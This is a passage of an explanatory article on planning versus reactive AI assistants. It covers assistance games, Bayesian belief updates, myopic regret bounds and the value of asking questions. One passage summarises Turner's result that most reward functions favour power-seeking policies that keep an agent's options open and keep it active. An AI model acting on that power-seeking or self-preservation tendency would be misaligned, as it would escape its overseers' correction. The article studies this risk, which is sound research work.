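# Planning and reactive AI assistants: which helps more, and how assistance relates to cooperative AI

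## What separates a planning assistant from a reactive one

An AI assistant acts for a person, for example by answering questions, writing code, booking travel or moving a robot arm. People rarely spell out everything they want, so the assistant works from their requests, their past behaviour, or both. A reactive assistant maps what it has seen directly to an action. A planning assistant first predicts what would follow from several possible actions, scores each predicted future with a model of the person's preferences, and then acts. Planning can make an assistant more useful, but it can also lead the assistant further from what the person wants when its model of their preferences is wrong.

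Suppose a user writes "book me a ticket to Portland". The user has one city in mind, and the assistant cannot tell which. From what it knows of the user, it gives Portland, Oregon, a probability of 0.6 and Portland, Maine, a probability of 0.4. The right ticket is worth +10 to the user. A ticket to the wrong city is non-refundable and worth −10, doing nothing is worth 0, and a question costs 1 for the delay and the bother. If the assistant books Oregon at once, the expected result is

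0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

In the field's standard terms, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation or history. "Always book the more likely city" is a policy, and so is "ask whenever two cities share a name". The *reward* is the number attached to an outcome, and it reflects the user's preferences, since the assistant has none of its own about the destination. The *belief* is the assistant's probability distribution over what the user might want, here 0.6 and 0.4. The *human model* is the assistant's prediction of what a person will do, given what that person wants. The belief depends heavily on this model. For example, a bare "Portland" is good evidence for Oregon if travellers to Maine nearly always name the state, but very weak evidence if they seldom do.

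A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a problem of choosing actions in sequence when part of the state is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The decision-maker keeps a belief about the hidden part and revises that belief as observations come in. In the booking example, the hidden part is the destination.

### The assistance game

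Fern, Natarajan and colleagues brought POMDPs to this problem in 2007 in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, with the person's goal as the hidden state. Their longer paper of the same title (2014) developed the idea into what they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and then the person and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal, and it may choose to do nothing on any turn. The problem's definition includes the states, the rewards and the person's policy, which need not be a good one.

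A second line of work came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a naive alignment strategy that people had in mind, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour and train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in learning a person's reward function and adopting it. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself, when its objective should stay fixed on the person's reward while its knowledge of that reward improves. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does a task efficiently, which leaves no room for someone who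 slows down to explain or demonstrate. They therefore made the person a second player in a game. Researchers now use the name *assistance game* for both formulations.

In the form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it, the game has these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- two action sets, Aᴴ for the person and Aᴿ for the assistant;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
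- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step both see the state, both act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward. A pair of policies, πᴴ for the person and πᴿ for the assistant, then has one shared expected return:

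J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ].

Because both players share this number, they have no conflict of interest and differ only in what they know. The definition also holds θ constant, so the assistant cannot change what the person wants. This is a strong assumption about people, and the mathematics below depends on it.

Now fix the person's policy πᴴ and look for the assistant's *best response*, the policy that does best against it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and others with the 2020 result that this search amounts to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They call it an assistance POMDP. The construction is short. Let the full state be the pair (s, θ), with s visible and θ hidden. The assistant chooses aᴿ. Nobody has to solve for the person's action any longer, since it is a random draw from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and so belongs to the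 environment, as weather would. The transition rule then produces the next world state, and θ stays where it was. What the assistant observes is the new state and the person's action, and since that action depends on θ, it is evidence about θ. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The assistant gives more weight to each θ that made the observed action likely, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Fern and colleagues use the same update for their hidden goals. The value of being in state s with belief b follows from the value of the states and beliefs that may come next:

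V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of E[ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ].

Because the new belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, an assistant that solves this equation takes into account what it will know later and how its present action affects that. Asking the user a question brings no reward by itself and can increase later reward only through its effect on b′.

What an assistant learns from a person's action depends on its model of how people choose actions, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A person and a robot make office supplies. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on paperclips as against staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with every θ equally likely and sees the person make two staples.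 If it assumes people do this only when θ is below 1/3, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and 90 staples have an expected worth of 75. If it assumes people make whatever is worth most on the spot, anyone with θ below 1/2 would make two staples, so the mean is 1/4 and 90 staples have an expected worth of 67.5. The robot should make staples in both cases, but the same observation leads it to different beliefs about the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the belief update depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely the observed action was under each θ.

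Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also arrive at a POMDP, but without holding the person's policy fixed. They imagine a coordinator who sets both policies before the person learns θ. At every step, the coordinator gives the person a rule that turns θ into an action, and gives the assistant an action. The coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so it is much easier than the general problem of two partners who each hold private observations. Its solution is the best the person and assistant could do with perfect coordination. But it assumes that someone can program both, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

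The two reductions therefore serve different purposes. A best response is the assistant's best policy for a person who behaves as the model predicts, so it is only as good as that prediction. The coordinator's solution gives an upper bound on how well the pair can do together. A more recent paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues also uses a joint benchmark. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies repeated interaction in which the assistant sees only the person's actions, and measures the assistant's shortfall against the best joint policies in hindsight.

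### Horizon, search and preferences

The terms "planning" and "reactive" combine three properties that can vary separately. One is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the assistant considers the results of its decisions. An assistant is *myopic* if it counts only the immediate result of an action (γ = 0 in the equation above). A myopic assistant may still search one step ahead. For example, it can use its belief about the user to score each available booking by its immediate expected reward, then take the best. The practical assistant of Fern and colleagues is close to myopic. After each user action, it updates its distribution over goals, builds a look-ahead tree of limited depth, "perhaps just depth one", and scores the ends of the branches with a myopic rule of thumb.

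Search can also take place at different times. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares agents that use a model when choosing each action with agents that use it beforehand to improve a policy. In the classical versions of these methods, decision-time planning did worse than background planning. In modern versions it did as well or better, both when the agent had to learn its model as it went and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a new task. These results are about reinforcement learning in general, with no person to help, so for assistants they are only a reason to leave open which timing is better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual argument for decision-time planning, which is that behaviour can adapt quickly if the model is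 accurate, but a person is hard to model accurately.

The remaining property is whether the assistant represents preferences explicitly, as a reward estimate or a belief that one could in principle read off and change. An assistant can account for distant outcomes without representing preferences this way. For example, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly the influence that the person's own actions have over what happens next. These assistants don't score outcomes with a model of the person's preferences, so they aren't planning assistants as defined here.

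An assistant can also behave as though it has an explicit model without having one. Training constrains what a network does on its training inputs. Two networks can behave identically on those inputs even if one tracks something like a belief about the user and the other relies on a large stock of habits. The difference may appear only in a situation that neither was trained on.

### Where common assistants fall

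Code autocomplete is the plainest example of a reactive assistant. It learns to predict what a programmer will type next and offers the prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues built an equivalent for the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house whose design only the player can see. They generated 10,000 episodes of a simulated player building, removed the house design from the data, and trained a network to predict the player's next action. At a setting that favours likely actions, the network builds only when it predicts the player's next action with high confidence. It has learned a lot about houses, but it chooses each action without taking the results into account.

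Imitating a human assistant goes a step further, because the recorded behaviour comes from someone who was trying to help. The Minecraft version fine-tuned the same network on the actions of an expert player in the assistant's role. Any foresight the network shows is copied from the expert. If the expert dug foundations early because walls would be needed later, the network may dig early too, without representing the walls or the reason.

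Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that has already been through pretraining and imitation of this kind. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response above the rejected one by minimising −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one, r the score and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training therefore represents preferences explicitly, but as a single score pooled over many annotators. When a user asks for Portland, the trained model has no separate distribution over what that user wants.

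RLHF in its usual single-turn form is also short-sighted. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, annotators compare conversations that differ only in the last message. They left full RLHF out of their Minecraft comparison partly because more than half of an assistant's actions there are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They also argue that training a model to produce one highly rated response discourages clarifying questions. That seems right as a tendency, though annotators who like being asked will reward a model for asking. Even then, single-turn training doesn't account for how useful the answer to the question would be later.

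Long-horizon reinforcement learning rewards the assistant over a whole task or conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error without a model of the environment. The assistant plays many episodes with a simulated person, and PPO uses the sum of later rewards to make each adjustment. Once trained, the network maps the history to an action in one pass. It may form an internal estimate of the person's goal, but the method doesn't require one.

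Robotics offers the opposite combination, with explicit goals and little use of uncertainty. In shared autonomy, a person and a system steer a robot together. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes most earlier methods as *predict-then-act*. The system works out which single goal the user has, and assists once it is confident enough. It may plan very well after that point, but until then it typically does nothing. A predict-then-act booking agent with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would wait at 0.6, even if some actions, such as finding out which dates the user has free, would be useful for either Portland.

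Javdani and colleagues instead treat the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP, so that a robot arm can orient the fork and move towards all the bites on the plate while it is still unsure which one the user wants. They approximate the solution because solving the POMDP exactly is intractable with continuous states and actions. For each goal, their method computes the long-run cost of each action as if that goal were known. It then averages these costs using the belief and takes the action with the lowest average. This assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the robot never acts in order to learn, even though it uses its whole belief and looks far ahead. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage for a robot arm, because the system will not oppose the user just to gather information. Full planning over beliefs drops the assumption and tracks how the belief would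 change along every predicted future, as the value equation requires.

| Assistant | Results it counts | Search in use | Model of this person's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | None | No | None |
| Imitation of a human assistant | None directly; copies someone who may have looked ahead | No | None |
| Single-turn RLHF | The rating of one response | No | None in use; a pooled score in training |
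| Long-horizon reinforcement learning | The whole task | No | None explicit |
| Predict-then-act | The whole task, once the goal seems clear | Often | One most likely goal |
| Averaging over goals (Javdani and colleagues) | The whole task, for each goal | Yes | A belief, treated as settled after one step |
| Full planning over beliefs | The whole task, including what the assistant will learn | Yes | A belief, revised along each future |

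The rows describe methods, and a product can combine them. For example, a language model trained with single-turn RLHF does a rough search when it writes out several courses of action and compares them before replying, regardless of what its training rewarded.

### A policy trained by search

AssistanceZero, the system named in the title of the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, is a test of how much the distinction between planning and reactive assistants depends on when search happens. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. A chess program is given the rules and a way to determine who has won, but an assistant isn't given the person's next action or the outcome they want, so its network has to predict both. The network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action,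 and a prediction of the goal, expressed as probabilities for the type of block at each location.

During training, the system chooses each action by simulation. It tries an assistant action, samples a response from the person's predicted behaviour, and averages the reward over the predicted goals. It repeats this from the resulting history, with a new goal prediction each time, until it reaches a point it has not yet explored, where it uses the estimate of future reward. Over many simulations, it tries promising actions most often. The network's policy output then learns to match these frequencies, so over repeated rounds the network becomes able to produce directly what previously required a search.

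Laidlaw and colleagues then switched off the search and let the policy output choose actions alone, and the assistant performed as well as before. It had become a reactive assistant by the definitions above, since it compared no futures when it acted. Yet its choices still reflected a horizon of the whole task, and an explicit model of goals had shaped them. The term "reactive" therefore describes how an assistant works in use, not how far ahead its behaviour reaches.

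The houses in the Minecraft experiment were new to the assistant, but the simulated person was the same one it had trained with, so the stored policy was used under the conditions it was trained for. Searching at the time of use should matter more when something changes. If the user's employer starts refunding wrong tickets, an assistant that searches can replace the −10 in its model and recalculate what to do about Portland. A stored policy will respond sensibly only if its training covered such cases. This is an inference from how the two work, and the experiment did not test it.

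A network with no search procedure attached may also do some searching internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that consult an explicit model of the world. It uses a definition without that requirement, so agents trained by trial and error alone can qualify. On that view, an assistant may plan even if its code contains no search routine.

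With search switched off, any advantage AssistanceZero has over PPO in that game must come from training, because both assistants take the whole task into account and neither runs an explicit search while assisting. AssistanceZero learned from search and from separate predictions of the goal and the person's behaviour, while PPO had to learn to predict and act at once from a single noisy reward.

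## When looking ahead should help, in theory

The theoretical case for looking ahead has four premises:

1. The person has a goal that the assistant cannot see.
2. What the assistant does now affects what it can find out and which outcomes stay possible.
3. Those effects come later, so the immediate reward of an action leaves them out.
4. With correct models of the person and the world, the best policy that counts later effects does at least as well, on average, as any policy that ignores them.

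If all four conditions hold, a long horizon never does worse on average than a short one, and it does better wherever the later effects would change the choice. This argument is only about the horizon, so it applies equally to a stored policy trained on whole tasks.

The Portland booking illustrates the premises. Suppose the user is in meetings all day, will name the city tomorrow, and can afford only one ticket. Booking Oregon today is still worth 2 on average. By tomorrow the fare will have risen, and the right ticket will be worth only 6 instead of 10. For a fee of 1, the airline will hold today's fare on both routes overnight. A myopic assistant compares only the immediate results, 2 for booking, 0 for waiting and −1 for the hold, and books Oregon. An assistant that looks one day ahead calculates 2 for booking, 6 for waiting and −1 + 10 = 9 for the hold, so it chooses the hold.

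The claim about correct models has a short proof. The search for the best policy covers every rule that turns histories into actions, including "take the highest immediate reward", and the maximum over a set can't be lower than the value of one of its members. But the guarantee holds only on average. Booking at once would have brought 10 instead of 9 if the user wanted Oregon all along, which has probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. The proof also applies only if the assistant finds the true maximum. An assistant that searches a few steps and then guesses the value of what lies beyond has no such guarantee, and may do worse than the myopic rule if its guesses are poor. And if the models are wrong, the assistant maximises the wrong quantity, a danger discussed in *Overreaching on a wrong estimate of what the person wants*.

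### Where the premises fail

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, point out that once the assistant knows the person's goal, its problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process over its own actions. Looking ahead can still help in that case. For example, an assistant booking a fully specified holiday still has to choose trains that connect. But the assistant has nothing left to learn about the person, so planning over future beliefs, which is harder, adds nothing.

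The goal may also be hidden from the person. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that assists someone in a bandit task, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The person doesn't know the reward function at first and learns it from the rewards they receive. Chan and colleagues note that methods that assume near-optimal choices can fail when people are still learning what they want. Someone who orders a different dish on each visit to a new restaurant may be trying things out. An assistant that treats each order as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusion, however far ahead it plans.

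In many everyday tasks, the assistant's actions affect what it learns less than they might seem to. Fern and colleagues observe that a person with a goal usually reveals it by pursuing it. Someone who opens "Projects" and then "2014" has ruled out most of the other folders on the computer, and the assistant can learn this just by watching. They expect purely or nearly myopic choices to work well in such cases, because the assistant doesn't need to act to get information. They also say that goals will not always become clear so quickly, and that non-myopic reasoning is then essential. This applies to the user who typed "Portland" and went into a meeting, since the assistant will learn nothing more by watching.

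When an assistant needs information from a person, it can learn in training to seek it. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant together with an agent that knew the current task. They gave the assistant no demonstrations of how to ask, but information-seeking and question-answering emerged from the shared objective. With a human partner, the trained assistant performed significantly better than the human did alone. If the objective had counted only immediate reward, the assistant would have had no reason to learn to ask.

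Timing can also remove the advantage of looking ahead. If all of an action's effects are immediate, a one-step score already includes them. If information arrives only when the task is nearly over, the assistant can't use it, although it may still have to plan for several goals at the same time.

### One policy for learning and acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two approaches. In one, a single policy both learns and acts. In the other, *reward learning*, a system collects feedback, fits a reward function to it and then optimises that function. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning corresponds to an assistance game with the added restriction that all communication comes before all acting. Lifting the restriction can't lower the best achievable result, because every policy that was allowed under it is still available.

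In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for a person who is out, and it doesn't know whether she would prefer apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough straight away. When she comes home, it asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. If she will be back too late for that, the robot uses the filling she is most likely to enjoy.

Suppose the dough takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, dinner is in three hours, and she returns in an hour and a half. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to either guess the filling now or wait until she returns to start, in which case the pie is ready after three and a half hours, too late for dinner. A robot that makes the dough while she is away can finish the pie after two and a half hours with the right filling. It can wait for her for up to two hours before it also has to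 guess.

The robot plans around feedback it has not yet received, so its plan has a branch for each possible answer. It also keeps its options open by starting with work that is useful whatever the answer, such as making dough, which suits all three pies. It puts off making a filling, which would rule out two of them, until it knows which pie is wanted.

The remaining behaviour is to ask only what matters to the task. In a variant of the example, the robot knows that she wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether she would want those in the compost or the rubbish bin. The robot checks the apples first and asks only if it finds worms. A system that must ask everything in advance has to ask about worms every time or never. If one batch in five has worms, asking every time wastes four out of five of those questions. The section *What asking is worth*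 covers how to weigh the burden of a question against its expected benefit.

The kitchen is a toy problem, small enough to solve exactly, so it shows what an ideal assistant would do but not what a real one will do. A programmer could also produce the same behaviour without planning, by writing the rules "do the shared steps first" and "don't ask until it matters" by hand, and a reward-learning system that alternated between asking and acting would recover part of the benefit. Fern and colleagues similarly concede that simpler engineered solutions could have handled their own test domains. They argue for the general framework because it lets a developer supply a model of the task and the user instead of foreseeing each situation and writing a rule for it. That advantage grows with the variety of situations, provided the model is good enough.

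### Acting before the goal arrives

In the kitchen, the robot can choose when to ask. Removing that choice isolates the value of keeping options open. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, formalises this as a *delayed-specification* game, in which an AI system starts without knowing the objective and a person communicates it later. Until then, the system does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

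In the notation of assistance games, suppose the person stays silent until time T and then reveals θ. The belief b stays the same until T, so the assistant should choose its early actions to maximise

E[ Σ_{t<T} γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) + γᵀ Σ_θ b(θ) V*_θ(s_T) ].

Here R̄ is the reward averaged over the belief, and V*_θ(s_T) is the most the assistant can still achieve from state s_T once it knows the goal is θ. The second term contains the option value because it takes the best result still achievable for each possible goal before averaging over goals. A state that is fairly good for every goal can therefore score higher than one that is ideal for the most likely goal and useless for the rest. For the booking assistant, the term is 10 after the overnight hold, since it can still get 10 under either goal, and 0 after it has bought the Oregon ticket.

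All this assumes that the person really will speak up. If the user names the city tomorrow with probability p, and the assistant otherwise has to book Oregon at the held fare, the hold is worth

−1 + 10p + 2(1 − p) = 1 + 8p.

When p is above 1/8, this exceeds the 2 from booking at once. Even unreliable feedback can justify paying to wait if the fee is small compared with the loss that waiting may prevent. With a fee of 5, the threshold would rise to 5/8.

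The second term matters most when actions are irreversible. Turner's example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward function right afterwards, but the equipment is still broken. A myopic assistant evaluates the harm of a breakage only under its current estimate, so it leaves out the loss of whatever else the equipment might have been needed for.

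The assistant still needs some idea of which goals are plausible, and the state of its environment can provide evidence. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that when people have been acting in an environment, its condition already reflects what they want. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in a busy hallway can infer that people have been walking around it. This evidence is best at showing what to leave alone, which people tend to forget to specify. On its own, it favours leaving everything as it is, so the robot usually has to combine it with other information before changing anything.

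Other methods protect options without a list of goals. Turner's *attainable utility preservation* rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to carry out a set of auxiliary tasks. In small grid worlds, this produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary tasks were random. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the person's options instead. It proposes an assistant that increases the person's empowerment, for cases where there are many potential goals or the candidates are hard to identify.

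It matters whose options the assistant preserves. In the delayed-specification game, it preserves its own, which helps the person only because the assistant will later adopt the person's goal. If it wouldn't, keeping its options open looks much less benign. Turner proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping the agent's own options open and staying active. The argument for option value therefore holds only if the assistant will adopt the person's goal when the person reveals it.

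### How hard the best policy is to find

The guarantee for looking ahead applies to the best policy, and nobody knows a practical way to compute that policy in general. Fern and Tadepalli prove that, for a hidden-goal Markov decision process, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some assistant policy can reach a target expected reward over a given horizon.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem (for example, as n²), however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a fast (polynomial-time) method for one would give a fast method for all of PSPACE. The class includes every problem in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time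 solution, but nobody has proved it.

The proof turns assistance into a game about a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The person picks one clause at random as their hidden goal. The person and the assistant then take turns setting variables, the person by coin flip and the assistant by choice. The reward is 1 if the hidden clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise. Since the coin flips carry no information about the hidden clause, the assistant can be certain of the reward only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true for every sequence of flips. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

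Sequential problems with hidden states usually get easier when the environment is deterministic, dropping from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, but hidden-goal problems remain PSPACE-complete because the person's behaviour can still be random. Fern and Tadepalli call the problems in the proof "quite pathological", since the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Real users seldom behave this way. The result therefore means that no efficient method can solve every case exactly, assuming PSPACE-complete problems can't be solved efficiently, as is commonly believed. Good approximations may still work well in ordinary cases.

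Planning is still difficult in practice. Fern and colleagues judged in 2014 that general POMDP solvers were too slow for interactive use, where the model of the user keeps changing and the assistant has to solve the problem again each time. Adding search to their myopic rule improved performance slightly but took significantly more computation. These difficulties arise even when the human model is known. Learning to coordinate with a person over repeated rounds is a separate problem, for which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first provably efficient algorithms.

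### When a myopic assistant is nearly as good

The best theoretical argument for a simple policy comes from the same paper by Fern and Tadepalli. They define a narrower problem, the *helper-action* Markov decision process, with these conditions:

- For every action the person can take, the assistant has one matching helper action, such as opening the door that the person would otherwise have to open.
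- If the person's next action matches the help, the person gains a bonus of 1. If not, the person gains nothing and loses nothing.
- The help has no other effect. What happens next depends on the person's action alone.
- The person is competent. In each state some set of actions is acceptable for the goal, and the person always picks from that set.
- The person takes the suggested action whenever it is acceptable.

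An assistant that knew the goal would collect the bonus at every step. Any other assistant's *regret* is how much less reward it collects, which here is the number of suggestions the person doesn't take up.

The myopic policy is easy to state. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with everything the person has done, each with its original probability. For each possible suggestion, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals for which that suggestion would be acceptable, and it offers the one with the highest total. It never considers what a suggestion might teach it. Fern and Tadepalli prove that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

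H = −Σ_g P(g) log₂ P(g),

which measures in bits how uncertain the assistant is at the start.

The proof shows that every failed suggestion at least halves the probability still on the list. Let M be the total probability of the listed goals. The assistant suggests action a, and the person does a* instead. Any goal that survives must make a* acceptable, since the person did it, and must make a unacceptable, since the person would otherwise have accepted it. There are two cases:

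- If the goals that accept a have a total of at least M/2, all of them drop out, and at most M/2 is left.
- If they have a total below M/2, so do the goals that accept a*, because the assistant chose the suggestion with the highest total. The survivors are among these, so again less than M/2 is left.

After n failures, the goals left on the list therefore have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means n ≤ log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this limit over all goals gives the entropy.

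With 16 equally likely goals, each has probability 1/16, so the person turns down at most log₂ 16 = 4 of the myopic rule's suggestions in the whole task, whichever goal is the true one. If the task has 50 steps, at least 46 suggestions succeed. Even a planner that never failed would gain at most four bonuses per task over the myopic rule. If one goal instead has probability 1/2 and the other 15 share the rest equally, the bound on the average number of rejections falls to about 2.95.

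Four failures matter little in a 50-step task, but in a four-step task they mean the assistant failed at every step. Fern and Tadepalli use a short task like this to show that the bound can't be improved by much. For example, a person might want one of 16 folders at the bottom of a tree that splits in two at each of four levels. At every level, any assistant has an even chance of suggesting the wrong branch, so even the best one fails twice on average. Planning doesn't help here because the assistant doesn't know the goal until the person moves.

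The myopic policy is exactly optimal in one special case. If the person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal, the suggestion can't influence what they do. The next state and the evidence about the goal are then the same whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant only has to maximise the immediate bonus. When several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can affect which one the person chooses, and therefore what follows. That small influence is enough to make finding the exact optimum PSPACE-complete again in random environments, although the entropy bound still holds.

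If the assistant starts from the wrong goal distribution, the limit on failures rises by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true distribution and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far the two differ. An assistant that treats all goals as equally likely still fails at most log₂ *n* times, where *n* is the number of goals. Mistakes by the person are a bigger problem, because the proof requires the true goal to stay on the list and one careless click can remove it. If the assistant allowed for careless clicks, it would rule out goals much more slowly, and the halving argument would no longer apply.

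### Which tasks meet the conditions

Autocomplete comes close to the ideal case, because a programmer who dislikes a suggestion can keep typing. Folder prediction does too. It suggests a few folders when someone saves a file, which saves some clicks if one is right and leaves the person where they were if none is. Fern and Tadepalli also list programs that learn to repeat a user's text edits, and Microsoft's Paperclip, which fits less well because it became notorious for interrupting people. Fern and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their 2014 paper that a wrong shortcut adds no "(physical)" cost. If each failed suggestion has a cost c in lost attention, the regret with 16 equally likely goals is at most 4(1 + c), which is small as long as c is small.

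A non-refundable ticket, a sent email, a file deleted without a backup and the broken machine in the factory all violate the conditions. In each case the action changes the state whether or not the person wanted it, and a mistake can do far more harm than missing a bonus. In the Portland example, the on-screen suggestion "Portland, Oregon?" is wrong with probability 0.4 but takes only a glance to check. Buying that ticket is wrong just as often, and a wrong purchase costs 10. Counting failures is therefore not enough, because a single failure may be unacceptable.

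Other tasks fail the conditions even without an irreversible step. Making dough earns nothing until there is a pie, so a policy that looks only for an immediate bonus has no reason to make it. The conditions also require the person to recognise good help. The model does not allow for a person accepting a bad suggestion, as when a programmer accepts ten lines of code with a subtle bug. It also leaves out any help that the person could not have provided alone, because each helper action matches one of the person's own. Laidlaw and colleagues object to autocomplete assistants on related grounds, because they think an assistant's actions should complement the user's rather than just predict or replace them.

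Many products mix the two kinds of action. An email assistant can be myopic at little risk when it proposes the next few words, but it needs to look ahead before it sends anything. Designers can turn an action such as a purchase into a suggestion by adding a confirmation step. Fern and Tadepalli think it reasonable in many domains for the user to have the final say. That protects users only if they read what they are approving, which they are unlikely to do when an assistant asks for approval forty times a day.

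## What asking is worth

Every question or confirmation takes some of the user's attention, so an assistant needs a way to tell which ones are worth it. The standard measure is the *value of information*, the expected gain in outcome from learning something before acting. Let U(a, b) be the expected result of action a under belief b. The value of a question is then

VoI = E[ max_a U(a, b′) ] − max_a U(a, b),

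where b′ is the belief after the answer, and the expectation runs over the answers the user might give. The assistant should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

In the original Portland booking, with a non-refundable ticket and no overnight hold, the assistant's best option without asking is to book Oregon, which is worth 2. If it asks first, it buys the right ticket whichever city the user names, which is worth 10. The value of the information is therefore 8. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves 9 for asking, compared with 2 for not asking.

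Whether the assistant should ask depends on how confident it is. If it gives the likelier city a probability of p, booking at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, while asking is still worth 9. The two are equal at p = 0.95, so asking is better below that. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the user were driving and a question subtracted 4 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.8. An assistant that uses the same threshold everywhere will therefore ask too often in some situations and too rarely in others.

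### Why free information can't lower the expected result

The value of information is never negative if we ignore the burden of getting it. The expected result of any single action is an average over the possible goals, weighted by the assistant's belief, so it is linear in that belief. In the Portland example, let p now be the probability of Oregon. Booking Oregon is worth 20p − 10, booking Maine is worth 10 − 20p and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant takes the best of the three, which is worth |20p − 10|. Its graph is a V, with a value of 10 at each end and 0 in the middle.

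The maximum of several linear functions is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An answer changes the belief, but the possible new beliefs average out to the old one. Here the belief moves to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6. By Jensen's inequality, the convex function's average over the new beliefs is at least its value at the old belief. The difference is the value of information, which here is 10 − 2 = 8.

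Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove the same result without geometry. An assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, so the best use of the answer can't be worse than that.

The result holds only if the answers arrive as often as the assistant's model predicts and asking changes nothing else, such as the fare. The assistant also has to be willing to change its action, since one that books Oregon whatever the user replies gains nothing by asking. The calculation also depends on the accuracy of the assistant's belief. An assistant that wrongly puts its confidence at 0.97 will book without asking, and *Overreaching on a wrong estimate of what the person wants* covers that problem.

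### Acting first and letting the user correct

Suppose the airline now lets the user change the ticket, at a total cost of k in fees and trouble. The assistant can book Oregon and wait for the user to object. The expected result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − k) = 10 − 0.4k.

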